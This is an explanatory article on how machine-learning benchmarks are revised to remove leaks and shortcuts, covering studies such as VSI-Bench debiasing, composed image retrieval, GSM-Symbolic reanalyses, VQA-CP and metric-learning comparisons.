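| After the extra training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
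| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

The extra training raised the model's score by 20.4 points on the original benchmark and 17.4 points on the debiased version. But on the original benchmark the model improved almost as much without the video as with it, so most of that gain did not reflect better spatial understanding. Even on the debiased version, about two thirds of the gain did not require the video.

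The fall in the trained model's text-only score, from 44.7 to 32.0, was almost certain in advance, because the rules target questions that text can answer. The gap between its scores with and without the video is more informative, and it widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. As a control, Brown and colleagues deleted a random 54% of the questions ten separate times. The gap stayed at 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so having fewer questions does not explain the wider gap. The scores imply that the video added only about 9 points on the deleted questions.

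Matched random removal does not control for the mix of questions, which the rules changed by deleting 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues also ran an automatic filter that removes the same fraction of every question type. It widened the gap to 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 after random removal, so roughly two points of widening remain when the mix stays the same.

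The result also depends on the model. Brown and colleagues tested seven, and the gap between scores with and without the video widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S and 4.3 for the trained LLaVA-Video, the two with the highest text-only scores. For the other five, it changed by between −0.5 and 2.2 points. InternVL2.5-26B lost about 7 points both with and without the video, so its gap barely changed. Either the deleted questions were easier for this model, or it had answered them from the text whether or not it was given the video.

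Brown and colleagues also pruned 100 of the 900 questions in MMMU, where they had found no learnable patterns. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B went from 6.7 points to 7.5, which is within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 produced by 1,000 random removals of the same size. They call this a weak control, because the same model's gap had hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

### The margin over a single input

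In composed image retrieval, a query combines a picture with a requested change, such as a photo of some drinks with the text "Show three bottles of soft drink". The model has to find the matching picture in a large collection. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, tested eleven models on four benchmarks with both inputs, with the text alone, and with the picture alone. They counted a query as solvable by a shortcut if any model ranked the matching picture in its top ten using only one input. In CIRR, a benchmark of everyday photographs, 83.6% of queries met this criterion.

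When they removed those queries, the top-ten success rate of one of the best models, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 70.1% to 17.2% on CIRR. Losing the shortcut can't explain the whole drop, because a query that the text alone can solve is also easy with both inputs. The filter also raises the share of bad queries, because if the listed target is wrong, no model can find it with any input and the query stays in the test. The researchers checked all 685 remaining CIRR queries by hand and found only 303 well formed. The most common fault was a requested change so vague that many pictures would fit. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 24.1% on the well-formed queries, so bad queries caused about 7 of the 53 percentage points lost.

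A better question for the revised benchmark is how much a model gains from having both inputs. The top-ten success rate can't answer it, because every single-input score on the filtered queries is zero by construction. Attimonelli and colleagues instead use nDCG, which gives credit for how high the target appears in the full ranking, and compute

composition gap = 1 − (best score with one input) / (score with both inputs)

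A gap of 0 means that a model does as well with one input as with two. The table gives the average gap over the eleven models, on the benchmark before the revision and on the queries that passed both the filter and the manual check.

| Benchmark | Queries solvable with one input (%) | Gap, full benchmark | Gap, checked queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | 83.6 | 0.137 | 0.361 |
| FashionIQ | 32.2 | 0.298 | 0.477 |
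| LaSCo | 38.7 | 0.069 | 0.209 |
| CIRCO | 74.5 | 0.470 | 0.562 |

On CIRR, one input alone was enough for about 86% of the ranking score on the full benchmark and about 64% on the checked queries. The models do combine pictures and text, and the advantage of doing so grew on every benchmark, even though nearly all success rates fell. Some of that growth follows from how the queries were selected, because Attimonelli and colleagues kept only those that these same eleven models had failed when given one input. They could remove that effect by using some models to choose the queries and others to measure the advantage.

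Success rates on the checked LaSCo queries can't be compared directly with those on the full benchmark. The researchers checked only a sample of the filtered queries, and half of that sample consisted of queries that at least one model had solved, compared with 11% of all the filtered LaSCo queries. MM-Embed, the best model on LaSCo, scored 18.2% on the full benchmark and 19.0% on the checked queries. If the checked set had the same proportions as the filtered benchmark, MM-Embed's score would be about 5%.

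### Equal training sets

Re-splitting a dataset changes the training set as well as the test set. In *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects using microscope images of cervical cells. Public datasets for cervical screening consist of small pictures of single cells, cut from larger images. After a random split, the training set usually contains other cells from the same larger image as a test cell, with the same stain, lighting and focus. Keeping all cells from a larger image on the same side of the split removes this leak, but the training cells then come from fewer images, and that loss of variety might by itself lower a network's score.

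Ghosh and colleagues preregistered a comparison of the two kinds of split on two datasets. On CRIC, where the larger image is a whole slide, average accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.4% with the split by slide. Accuracy had been far too high, since the error rate more than doubled. But the comparisons between networks were nearly right, because all six lost between 11.6 and 12.8 points and the lead of one over another changed by at most 1.2 points.

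They repeated the random split on CRIC with a training set of matched size to rule out an effect of the number of training cells. The drop was 12.11 points, compared with 12.08 before. But equal numbers of cells can come from different numbers of slides, so this control does not rule out an effect of variety in the training data.

On the other dataset, SIPaKMeD, twelve networks lost 0.97 points on average. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.82. Tau is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so about six of the 66 pairs of networks changed order.

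Ghosh and colleagues then tested variety separately. They fixed one test set and trained networks on 1,100 cells drawn from either 504 or 720 larger images, with or without neighbours of the test cells. Including neighbours raised accuracy by 1.73 points on average. Without neighbours, using 720 images instead of 504 changed accuracy by 0.00 points, with a margin of about 0.65 either way. The drop on SIPaKMeD therefore comes from the leak, not from the loss of variety. They did not repeat this experiment on CRIC, so they describe the 12-point drop there only as consistent with a leak.

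The researchers also tried to detect the leak by looking inside the trained networks, without re-splitting the data. A simple classifier could tell which larger image a cell came from, about 100 times more often than chance, using the network's internal features. But erasing most of this information did not change the advantage of the leaky split. Heat maps of the image regions that drove the networks' decisions also looked the same for leaky and clean networks, with 21.8% of the weight outside the cell in both. Only recolouring each test cell to match an unseen image of the same cell type made a difference, cutting the leak's effect from 1.72 points to 0.46. Finding information about a shortcut inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it, and these tools can miss a shortcut that it does use.

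### Methods that cannot use the shortcut

If a revision removes only the shortcut, a method that can't use it should score about the same before and after. Gupta's study of purchasing records includes a program that always answers with the most common product code. It doesn't read the text, so repeated text can't help it. If its score fell on a new split, the cause would be a change in the mix of codes. But this program is a limited control, because its score would not change if the remaining texts were harder to classify.

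A more sensitive check is to test a real model that can't use the shortcut. When Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicate nodes from the Squirrel dataset, the accuracy of a ResNet given no links between nodes did not fall, so the filtered data were no harder for it. Greater difficulty therefore can't explain why accuracy fell so much for the version that also received each node's list of neighbours.

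Another approach is to remove the leak in several ways and check whether the gains are similar. Gupta split the purchasing data in three stricter ways, by keeping identical texts together, testing on later periods, or testing on suppliers missing from the training set. On the Washington data, DistilBERT and the lookup program had looked equal after the random split, but DistilBERT led by 2.3 to 3.6 points on all three stricter splits. Each split changes the difficulty differently, so a quirk of one split is unlikely to have produced this lead. Some repeated text remains in the later-period and new-supplier splits, at 27.2% and 41.9% of test lines, compared with 61.2% in the random split.

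### Adding the leak instead of removing it

Researchers can also keep the test fixed and add a leak on purpose. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, did this with five common mistakes on eight small tabular datasets. The study paired each leaky run with a clean run that used the same method, training rows and test rows, giving 600 pairs. Because the test was equally difficult in both runs, the difference between their scores measures how much the leak helped that method.

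Adding exact copies of a fifth of the test rows to the training set raised the AUC of a random forest by 0.0255 and that of logistic regression by 0.0065. A random forest combines many decision trees, and decision trees also gained from copied rows in Roth's experiment. Logistic regression fits one weight per column, so it can't easily memorise a row.

A different leak reversed the advantage. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each table and kept the 25 columns that best separated the two classes. In the leaky version, the selection also used the labels of the test rows, so some of the chosen columns matched those labels by luck. Logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour method each gained about 2.5 points, and the random forest gained 0.74, probably because it can ignore useless columns.

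So one leak gives the random forest an advantage of about 1.9 points, and the other gives logistic regression an advantage of about 1.8. A published difference of that size between these two methods could come entirely from a leak, and which method came out ahead would depend on which mistake the researchers had made. Two other mistakes, using the test rows to compute each column's average and spread and using them to fill in missing values, changed the AUC by about a tenth of a point or less on average.

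The size of a leak also depends on the data. In another experiment, Sharma assigned each row to a random category, then replaced the category with the average outcome of its rows, including the test rows. Although the categories were meaningless, this raised the AUC of logistic regression by 5.87 points when each category had about two rows and by 0.61 points when each had fifty. With two rows, each test row's own label makes up about half of the average.

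### How much of a drop is chance?

Even when the test has not become harder, a score on 100 questions can easily fall by several points by chance. One dispute about this concerns GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that many language models may have seen in training. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. A model that had memorised the original questions should do worse on the variants, and 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than the centre of their scores on the 50 variant sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the test questions might have leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

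Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that the results did not support such a strong conclusion. With 100 original questions, the score of a model that is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about five points, which is close to many of the reported drops. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and for the other 21 the difference could be chance. Because related models tend to make the same mistakes and so are not independent evidence, they also pooled seven models from different families, and found weak evidence of a general drop.

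They had only the total scores, so they had to treat the originals and the variants as unrelated sets of questions, which wastes information. A model that fails a question about trains with the old numbers will probably fail it with new ones too, and those failures don't show the effect of changing the numbers.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and compared each question with its own variants. Their statistical model for each language model is

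log-odds of a right answer = *u* + *v* × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original)

Each of the 100 questions has its own *u*, which measures how easy the question is for the model, whatever numbers it contains. A single *v*, shared by all the questions, measures the effect of using a variant. To estimate the uncertainty in *v*, the researchers resampled the 100 questions with replacement, keeping each question together with all its variants, and estimated *v* again. They did this 2,000 times. If nearly all the estimates were negative, the drop was unlikely to depend on which questions were in the set. Treating the 5,000 variants as independent would have made the results look much more certain than they were, because the variants come from only 100 problems.

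For eight of the 20 models, the drop was significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that the probability of a difference this large if the variants had no effect (the p-value) was below 5%. But across 20 such tests, we should expect about one false alarm even if no model is affected. The Holm correction guards against this by ordering the models by p-value and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. After this correction, only Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still had a significant drop.

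| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.0 | 69.9 | 0.078 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-7B | 48.0 | 47.7 | 0.954 | 1.000 |

The other 19 models may also have been affected. The correction is designed to identify individual models with great confidence, so it can miss a moderate drop that many models share. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 points, which suggests that the variants really were a little harder for most of them. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions.

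The new scores also differ a lot from the old ones for some models. Gemma-7B fell from 50% to 25.6% in the original study and was one of the three models with a significant drop in the analysis by Ivanova and colleagues, but it lost only 0.3 points in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the published versions of the models changed or that the prompts differed slightly.

The drop may also be due to the larger numbers in the variants. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template printed in the original paper draws the total number of toys from between 100 and 500, while the original question has 62. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that question by 4.5 points, compared with its reported drop of 5.9 points on the whole test. Długosz and colleagues later confirmed the shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. When they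 controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect of using a variant was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models.

Changing the answer format can help to separate arithmetic errors from memorisation. When Długosz and colleagues had Phi-2 write a short program for each question and let a computer do the calculation, its score on the originals rose only from 60.0% to 66.0%, but its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 63.8%. If Phi-2 had merely memorised the original questions, it should still have failed on many of the variants. Its 20-point drop without programs is therefore more likely to have come from arithmetic with larger numbers.

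Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added a remark meant to be irrelevant to each question, and here the drops were too large to be chance. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They never released these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with 945 new ones. GPT-4o and two newer models again did much worse, but many of the remarks were ambiguous. One gave last season's weight for the same bags, and a careful reader might wonder which weight to use. A second AI model judged only 117 of the remarks truly irrelevant, and on those questions the three models lost 0 to 2 points, which is within chance.

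With only 117 questions, a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed. The filter may also have removed the most tempting remarks along with the ambiguous ones, which would have made the test easier as well as fairer.

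## Can a revised benchmark mislead in its turn?

Some of the repairs described so far missed faults and needed repairs themselves. The two-option version of TruthfulQA removed the odd-one-out shortcut but kept the giveaway in the wording, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. A repair can also create a new shortcut, as happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about photographs.

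### Making the usual answer the wrong one

*Making the V in VQA Matter* introduced VQA v2, a revised benchmark, but models could still guess many of its answers from the question alone. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues therefore re-split it into VQA-CP ("changing priors"), so that a model relying on the usual answer to each type of question would fail.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) explains the construction. Each question belongs to one of 65 types according to its first few words, such as "Is there a". Agrawal and colleagues grouped the questions by type and answer, and assigned each group at random to the training or the test set. For example, the "Is there a" questions with the answer "yes" might go into the training set and those with the answer "no" into the test set. A model that has learned to say "yes" to such questions would then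 get all the ones in the test set wrong.

Scores on VQA-CP rose quickly, from 31.3% for the method proposed with the benchmark to 52.0% for Learned-Mixin+H, a 2019 method. Part of that rise was unrelated to shortcuts, because a newer standard model with no special protection against them scored 38.8%.

### Guessing the opposite

The re-split introduced a new regularity, in which answers that are common in training are rare in the test. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the photograph and guesses each answer with a probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. If 90% of the training answers to a type of question are "yes" and 10% are "no", the program answers "no" nine times out of ten. It got 83.3% of the yes/no questions and 49.3% of the questions with a number as the answer right, compared with 72.8% and 31.1% for the best published results.

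The published scores imply that about 44% of the test questions have a yes, a no or a number as the answer. The program gets almost nothing right on the rest, which have too many possible answers. But someone who used the program for the yes, no and number questions and the standard model for the others would score about 56%, more than any published method in the comparison.

The table shows this program alongside two other simple methods. One blocks the standard model's highest-scoring answer. The other trains the model on extra copies of the questions paired with random photographs, and penalises it for giving the right answer to them.

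| Method | VQA-CP test (%) | Yes/no questions in that test (%) | Held-out training questions (%) | VQA v2, after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 38.8 | 43.0 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| Guess by training frequency | 10.4 | 25.9 | 37.6 | 32.0 |
| Guess by inverse frequency | 31.8 | 83.3 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| Forbid the favourite answer | 40.6 | 82.4 | 30.9 | 31.8 |
| Random photographs, moderate penalty | 51.2 | 75.1 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
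| Random photographs, strong penalty | 55.4 | 83.9 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

With the strong penalty, a simple method beat every published method on the VQA-CP test. But the same model scored 10.5 points below the standard model on 8,000 questions held out from the training set. It had improved on questions whose usual answers had been reversed and got worse on ordinary ones.

Most researchers could not see this trade-off because they measured performance on ordinary data by retraining their method on VQA v2 and testing it there. In VQA v2, "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so a method that avoids the usual answer does little harm to performance. After retraining, the strong penalty lowered the score by only 2.7 points.

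Most of them had also chosen their settings on the test set, because VQA-CP came without a validation set. This is riskier than on a random split, where the settings that suit the test set are usually close to those that suit the training data. On VQA-CP they can be very different, so researchers who keep whatever scores best will drift towards methods that reverse the answers, even without intending to. Teney and colleagues deliberately did the same when they chose the strength of their own penalty by its test scores, so their 55.4% has the same flaw.

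Some progress was real. Teney and colleagues recommend looking only at questions whose answer isn't yes, no or a number, because these are hard to game. Three published methods beat their own baselines by 1.4 to 4.7 points on these questions, and their scores on held-out training questions differed from the baselines' by −0.8 to 1.4 points. By contrast, about 11 of the 13 points by which Learned-Mixin+H beat the standard model came from the questions that are easy to game.

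### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

Two of the methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to base its answers on the regions of a photograph that people consider relevant. They scored 8 to 10 points above the standard model, and this training was a plausible explanation for the gain. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested that explanation by giving the methods useless guidance.

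| Regions the model learned to favour | HINT, test (%) | HINT, training (%) | SCR, test (%) | SCR, training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance (standard model) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant, according to people | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

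Pointing the model at the wrong regions helped just as much as pointing it at the right ones. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gains came from regularisation, because the extra training objective kept the model from fitting the usual answers so closely. They then replaced the guidance with a rule that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this rule to only 1% of the training data brought the test score to 48.9%.

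Both methods relied on relevant regions more often when trained with human guidance than with useless guidance. But even with human guidance, only 30% of HINT's right answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

Shrestha and colleagues also treat the fall in training accuracy as a warning sign, because a model that really used the photograph should do well on both sets. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments with random regions. The usual answers are a good guide to the training questions, so any method that stops using them can be expected to lose some accuracy there.

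The idea behind these methods may still be sound. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image data given to the models often lacks the relevant object, so the methods were trained and tested on inaccurate information. When they corrected this, the methods worked much better. That is a reason to test the methods again under better conditions, but it does not show that the original explanation for the gains on VQA-CP was right.

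### Rewriting questions that a model may have seen

For language models, the usual repair is to rewrite test questions that may have been in the training data. A rewritten question should be new enough that having seen the old one doesn't help, but should still test the same thing. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties for 20 ways of updating a benchmark, using ten models and five benchmarks.

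They started with models that showed no sign of having seen the benchmarks, then deliberately trained a copy of each on the test questions, so that they had a clean and a contaminated version of each model. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting. *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. The table gives average scores on MMLU after the heavier of two kinds of contamination, which was three rounds of training on the benchmark alone.

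| Update | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translate into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Six changes combined (MPA) | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Write new, more analytical questions | 0.666 | 0.964 |

Sun and colleagues found that only larger changes to the questions did much to reduce the benefit of having seen them, and those changes altered the test. Each of the 16 methods that try to preserve a question's meaning was not significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged questions on at least one benchmark where it applied. The four methods that generate new questions were more resistant on both benchmarks where they were tried, but they had low fidelity to the original test.

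Two examples show how a rewrite can go wrong. One TruthfulQA question is about the age at which you can vote. A rewrite added a passage about democratic principles and changed the question to the minimum age in the United States, which made the benchmark's original answer wrong. In the second example, a question about the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide became a request to compare that reaction with other neutralisation reactions, which is much harder.

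Sun and colleagues acknowledge that low fidelity is not always a fault. If a model gets 70% of the questions right on each of two unrelated tests, its results will match on 58% of question pairs by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Results on new questions can't be expected to match much more often than that, but the questions may still rank models correctly. Fidelity matters most when researchers present the new score as a corrected version of the old one.

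High fidelity can also be misleading. On RepliQA, a benchmark about fictional people and places, translating the questions into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.959, which looks like an almost perfect repair. But every method tested had a fidelity above 0.95 on this benchmark, probably because the clean models could answer very few of its questions in any version, and a question that a model gets wrong both before and after the revision counts as a match.

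Some of the starting models may also have trained on the benchmarks. One of the three checks for this was Min-K%, which did no better than guessing on CheckMIABench. None of the models could have trained on RepliQA, because it came out too late.

### An average gap of zero

Instead of rewriting the questions, some researchers change how a contaminated model generates its answers, to suppress what it memorised. They usually judge success by whether the model's average score returns to that of a clean model. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, show that the average can match even if no single question has been restored. Take a test with two questions and record how often each model solves them:

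| | Clean model (%) | Contaminated model (%) | After suppression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Question 2 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The average gap to the clean model is now zero. But the model still solves the first question 30 points too often, and it solves the second 30 points too rarely. Hou and colleagues propose the *aggregate of per-question probability gaps*, or A-PPG, which takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging:

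A-PPG = (|0.50 − 0.20| + |0.50 − 0.80|) / 2 = 0.30

A-PPG would be zero only if every solve rate were back to normal, but in practice it can't quite reach zero because the solve rates are estimates. When Hou and colleagues sampled the same clean model twice, with 50 answers per question each time, the average gap was 0.041.

They tested the measure on a Llama-2 model they had trained on 660 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. LNE-blocking, a repair method, cut A-PPG from 0.379 to 0.188, so about half of the distortion remained. The average gap fell much further, from 0.319 to 0.024, which makes the repair look nearly complete.

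A-PPG can also mislead. The clean model solved only about 22% of the questions on average, so a method that makes the model fail every question gets an A-PPG of 0.219, better than two of the three earlier repair methods. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by how often the clean model solves them and weight the groups equally. On this stratified measure, making the model fail every question scores worst (0.490), and LNE-blocking is only slightly better than doing nothing (0.293 against 0.326). Hou and colleagues' method does best, at 0.191. They designed both the method and the measure, but the method also has the lowest A-PPG, so its lead doesn't depend on the grouping.

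### When the scores follow a straight line

A repair can also fail by leaving the shortcut as useful as before. Researchers often build tests from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital, to check whether models depend on features that don't carry over. On many of these tests, models' scores rise in a straight line with their scores on data from the training source. People usually take this as good news, since a model that relied on a shortcut should do well on data from the training source and badly on the new test.

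Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many domain generalization benchmarks contain no shift that would make a shortcut harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube.

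Suppose researchers test several such models at a second hospital where treated patients also have tubes. The models that are best at spotting tubes will score highest at both hospitals, so plotting one hospital's scores against the other's will give a rising line. The same models will do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet. The line shows only that tubes are as good a clue at the second hospital as at the first.

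In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures inside existing tests. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for test items on which models that scored better on ordinary data did worse. On a chest X-ray test, the correlation between scores on ordinary data and on shifted data was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on a subset of 77% of them. On wildlife camera photographs it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of about 16%, which included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures.

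The search was designed to find negative correlations, so some of those it found could be artefacts. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against that by measuring the correlations on models that the search hadn't used. On random subsets, the correlations stayed positive. The selected subsets therefore probably reflect something real about the images, though a correlation doesn't show how many points the better models lost. The effect varies a lot between datasets. On PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the correlation was −0.33 on a subset of 8% of the images and close to zero on a subset of 60%.

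A rising line can mean that the test never challenged the shortcut, but it can also mean, more harmlessly, that the models didn't rely much on it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to break the line. The models were trained on handwritten digits whose colour gave a clue to the answer, then tested on digits where the clue was weaker. The two scores rose together when few training labels were wrong and moved in opposite directions when many were, although the test weakened the shortcut in both cases.

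On ImageNet, the line is good evidence that years of tuning had not inflated the gains. But it can't show whether the classifiers relied on shortcuts, such as recognising sand instead of camels. Recht and colleagues collected the new images in the same way as the old ones, so if camels stood on sand in the old test, they probably did in the new one too.

### When has a revision worked?

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend tests on which scores don't rise along with scores on ordinary data, but this advice would not have prevented the trouble with VQA-CP. As the penalty got stronger, scores on VQA-CP rose and scores on ordinary questions fell, so VQA-CP fits their advice. It did challenge the old shortcut, but methods could score better on it by using a new one.

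A revised benchmark should therefore hold up against someone who knows how it was revised. VQA-CP removed the old shortcut, since guessing the most common training answer scored only 10.4%, but guessing the less common one scored 83% on yes/no questions. Brown and colleagues train a model on most of the test questions without the pictures. Their method would have found the new shortcut, because it can detect any pattern in the answers, including one that the revision introduced.

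A revised benchmark also has to measure the same ability as the original. If questions were rewritten, a clean model's results on each version of a question give some evidence of this, but people still have to check the questions whose results changed. If items were deleted or the data was re-split, the control is a method that can't use the shortcut.

Finally, the new test has to make the old shortcut useless or harmful, and the best check is to run a model known to use it. Platonov and colleagues' filter for the Squirrel dataset passed both checks, since only the version of ResNet that could recognise duplicates lost accuracy. The filter could still have created a new shortcut, but deleting duplicate nodes is much less likely to do so than reversing the usual answer to every type of question.

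## What should a paper show before it claims progress on a revised benchmark?

Even a sound revision can produce a false gain if researchers put more effort into one method than another. This is common, because most comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, and its inventors know it better than they know the competing methods. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warn that such comparisons usually favour the new method. They cite a study of methods for predicting survival times in which the ranking depended so heavily on the choice of datasets, metric and averaging that even a simple baseline could reach almost any rank.

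### Equal effort for old methods

*Metric learning* trains a network to map images to points so that pictures of the same kind lie close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. For about four years, papers reported large gains, often more than doubling the performance of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) left the benchmarks unchanged and found that most of the gains came from unequal comparisons.

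One widely cited 2017 paper compared its method, built on a network called ResNet50, with rivals built on the weaker GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already matched 48.7% of the pictures in a bird dataset to the right species, against 41.1% for GoogleNet. The code for a 2019 paper contained a training trick that added two points on the same dataset, but the paper did not mention it. Many papers also gave very low scores for two classic methods from 2006, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss. Some of these scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small part of each batch of training images and set a key parameter to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later researchers copied the scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

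Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and 50 rounds of automatic search for good settings, then trained each method ten times. The table shows, for five of the 14 methods, how often a test picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same category, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Year | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 0.2 |
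| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 0.3 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 ± 0.3 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 75.8 ± 0.1 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 72.6 ± 0.3 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 76.1 ± 0.2 |

The contrastive loss scored highest of all 14 methods on the bird dataset. Musgrave and colleagues call the improvements since 2006 "marginal at best", which is a little harsh for the car dataset, where CosFace made a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss. But many papers had claimed to more than double the contrastive loss's accuracy, and no method came close to that in this comparison.

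FastAP's low scores are partly due to the shared settings. When Musgrave and colleagues increased the batch size on the bird dataset from 32 pictures to 256, FastAP did about as well as the other methods. Forcing the same settings on every method can therefore be unfair, and equal effort means giving each method the same budget for finding its own best settings.

If researchers tune the old methods properly for the first time when they run a revised benchmark, the gain may shrink because of the tuning rather than the shortcut's removal. The published lead of ComplEx over TransE on knowledge graphs mixed these two effects. To separate them, researchers have to train every method on both versions with the same search budget. Outsiders can't retrain large language models, so the nearest substitute is to run the same models on both versions with the same prompts and tools.

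### Civil wars and logistic regression

An equal budget doesn't help if a leak favours one kind of method. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which found leaks in 294 papers in total. That counts known cases and doesn't estimate how common leaks are. In a longer list at Princeton University, a review in law found faults in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan think their total is too low because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

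They themselves checked the code for research that predicts civil wars from variables such as national income and poverty. Of 124 papers, 12 made predictions on separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex models, such as random forests, beat logistic regression. In three of them, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, or had reused data prepared that way. In the fourth, some input variables were stand-ins for the outcome.

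After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex models' lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had also helped logistic regression, but the complex models could fit the false patterns more closely.

In Sharma's experiment on small tables, by contrast, using the test rows to fill in missing values hardly changed the AUC. The type of mistake is therefore a poor guide to how much it distorts the results, and researchers who find a leak have to rerun the comparison to learn how much of the gain it explains.

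Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without a significance test or measure of uncertainty. One of the papers without a leak reported an AUC of 0.85 for its model, but its test data included only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four baselines.

### Choosing settings and splitting the data

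Researchers need separate validation data for choosing settings, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. If twenty settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 points too high. The score of a competing method that the researchers ran only once isn't inflated in this way. Most of the metric learning papers had no validation set, and researchers made the same mistake on VQA-CP.

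The validation data must be as free of the shortcut as the test data. Suppose researchers split brain scans by patient for the test but divide the remaining scans into training and validation sets without regard to patient. Tuning on that validation set will then favour settings that help the network recognise patients. Musgrave and colleagues avoided this problem by validating each network on categories it had not seen in training, because their test pictures also came from unseen categories.

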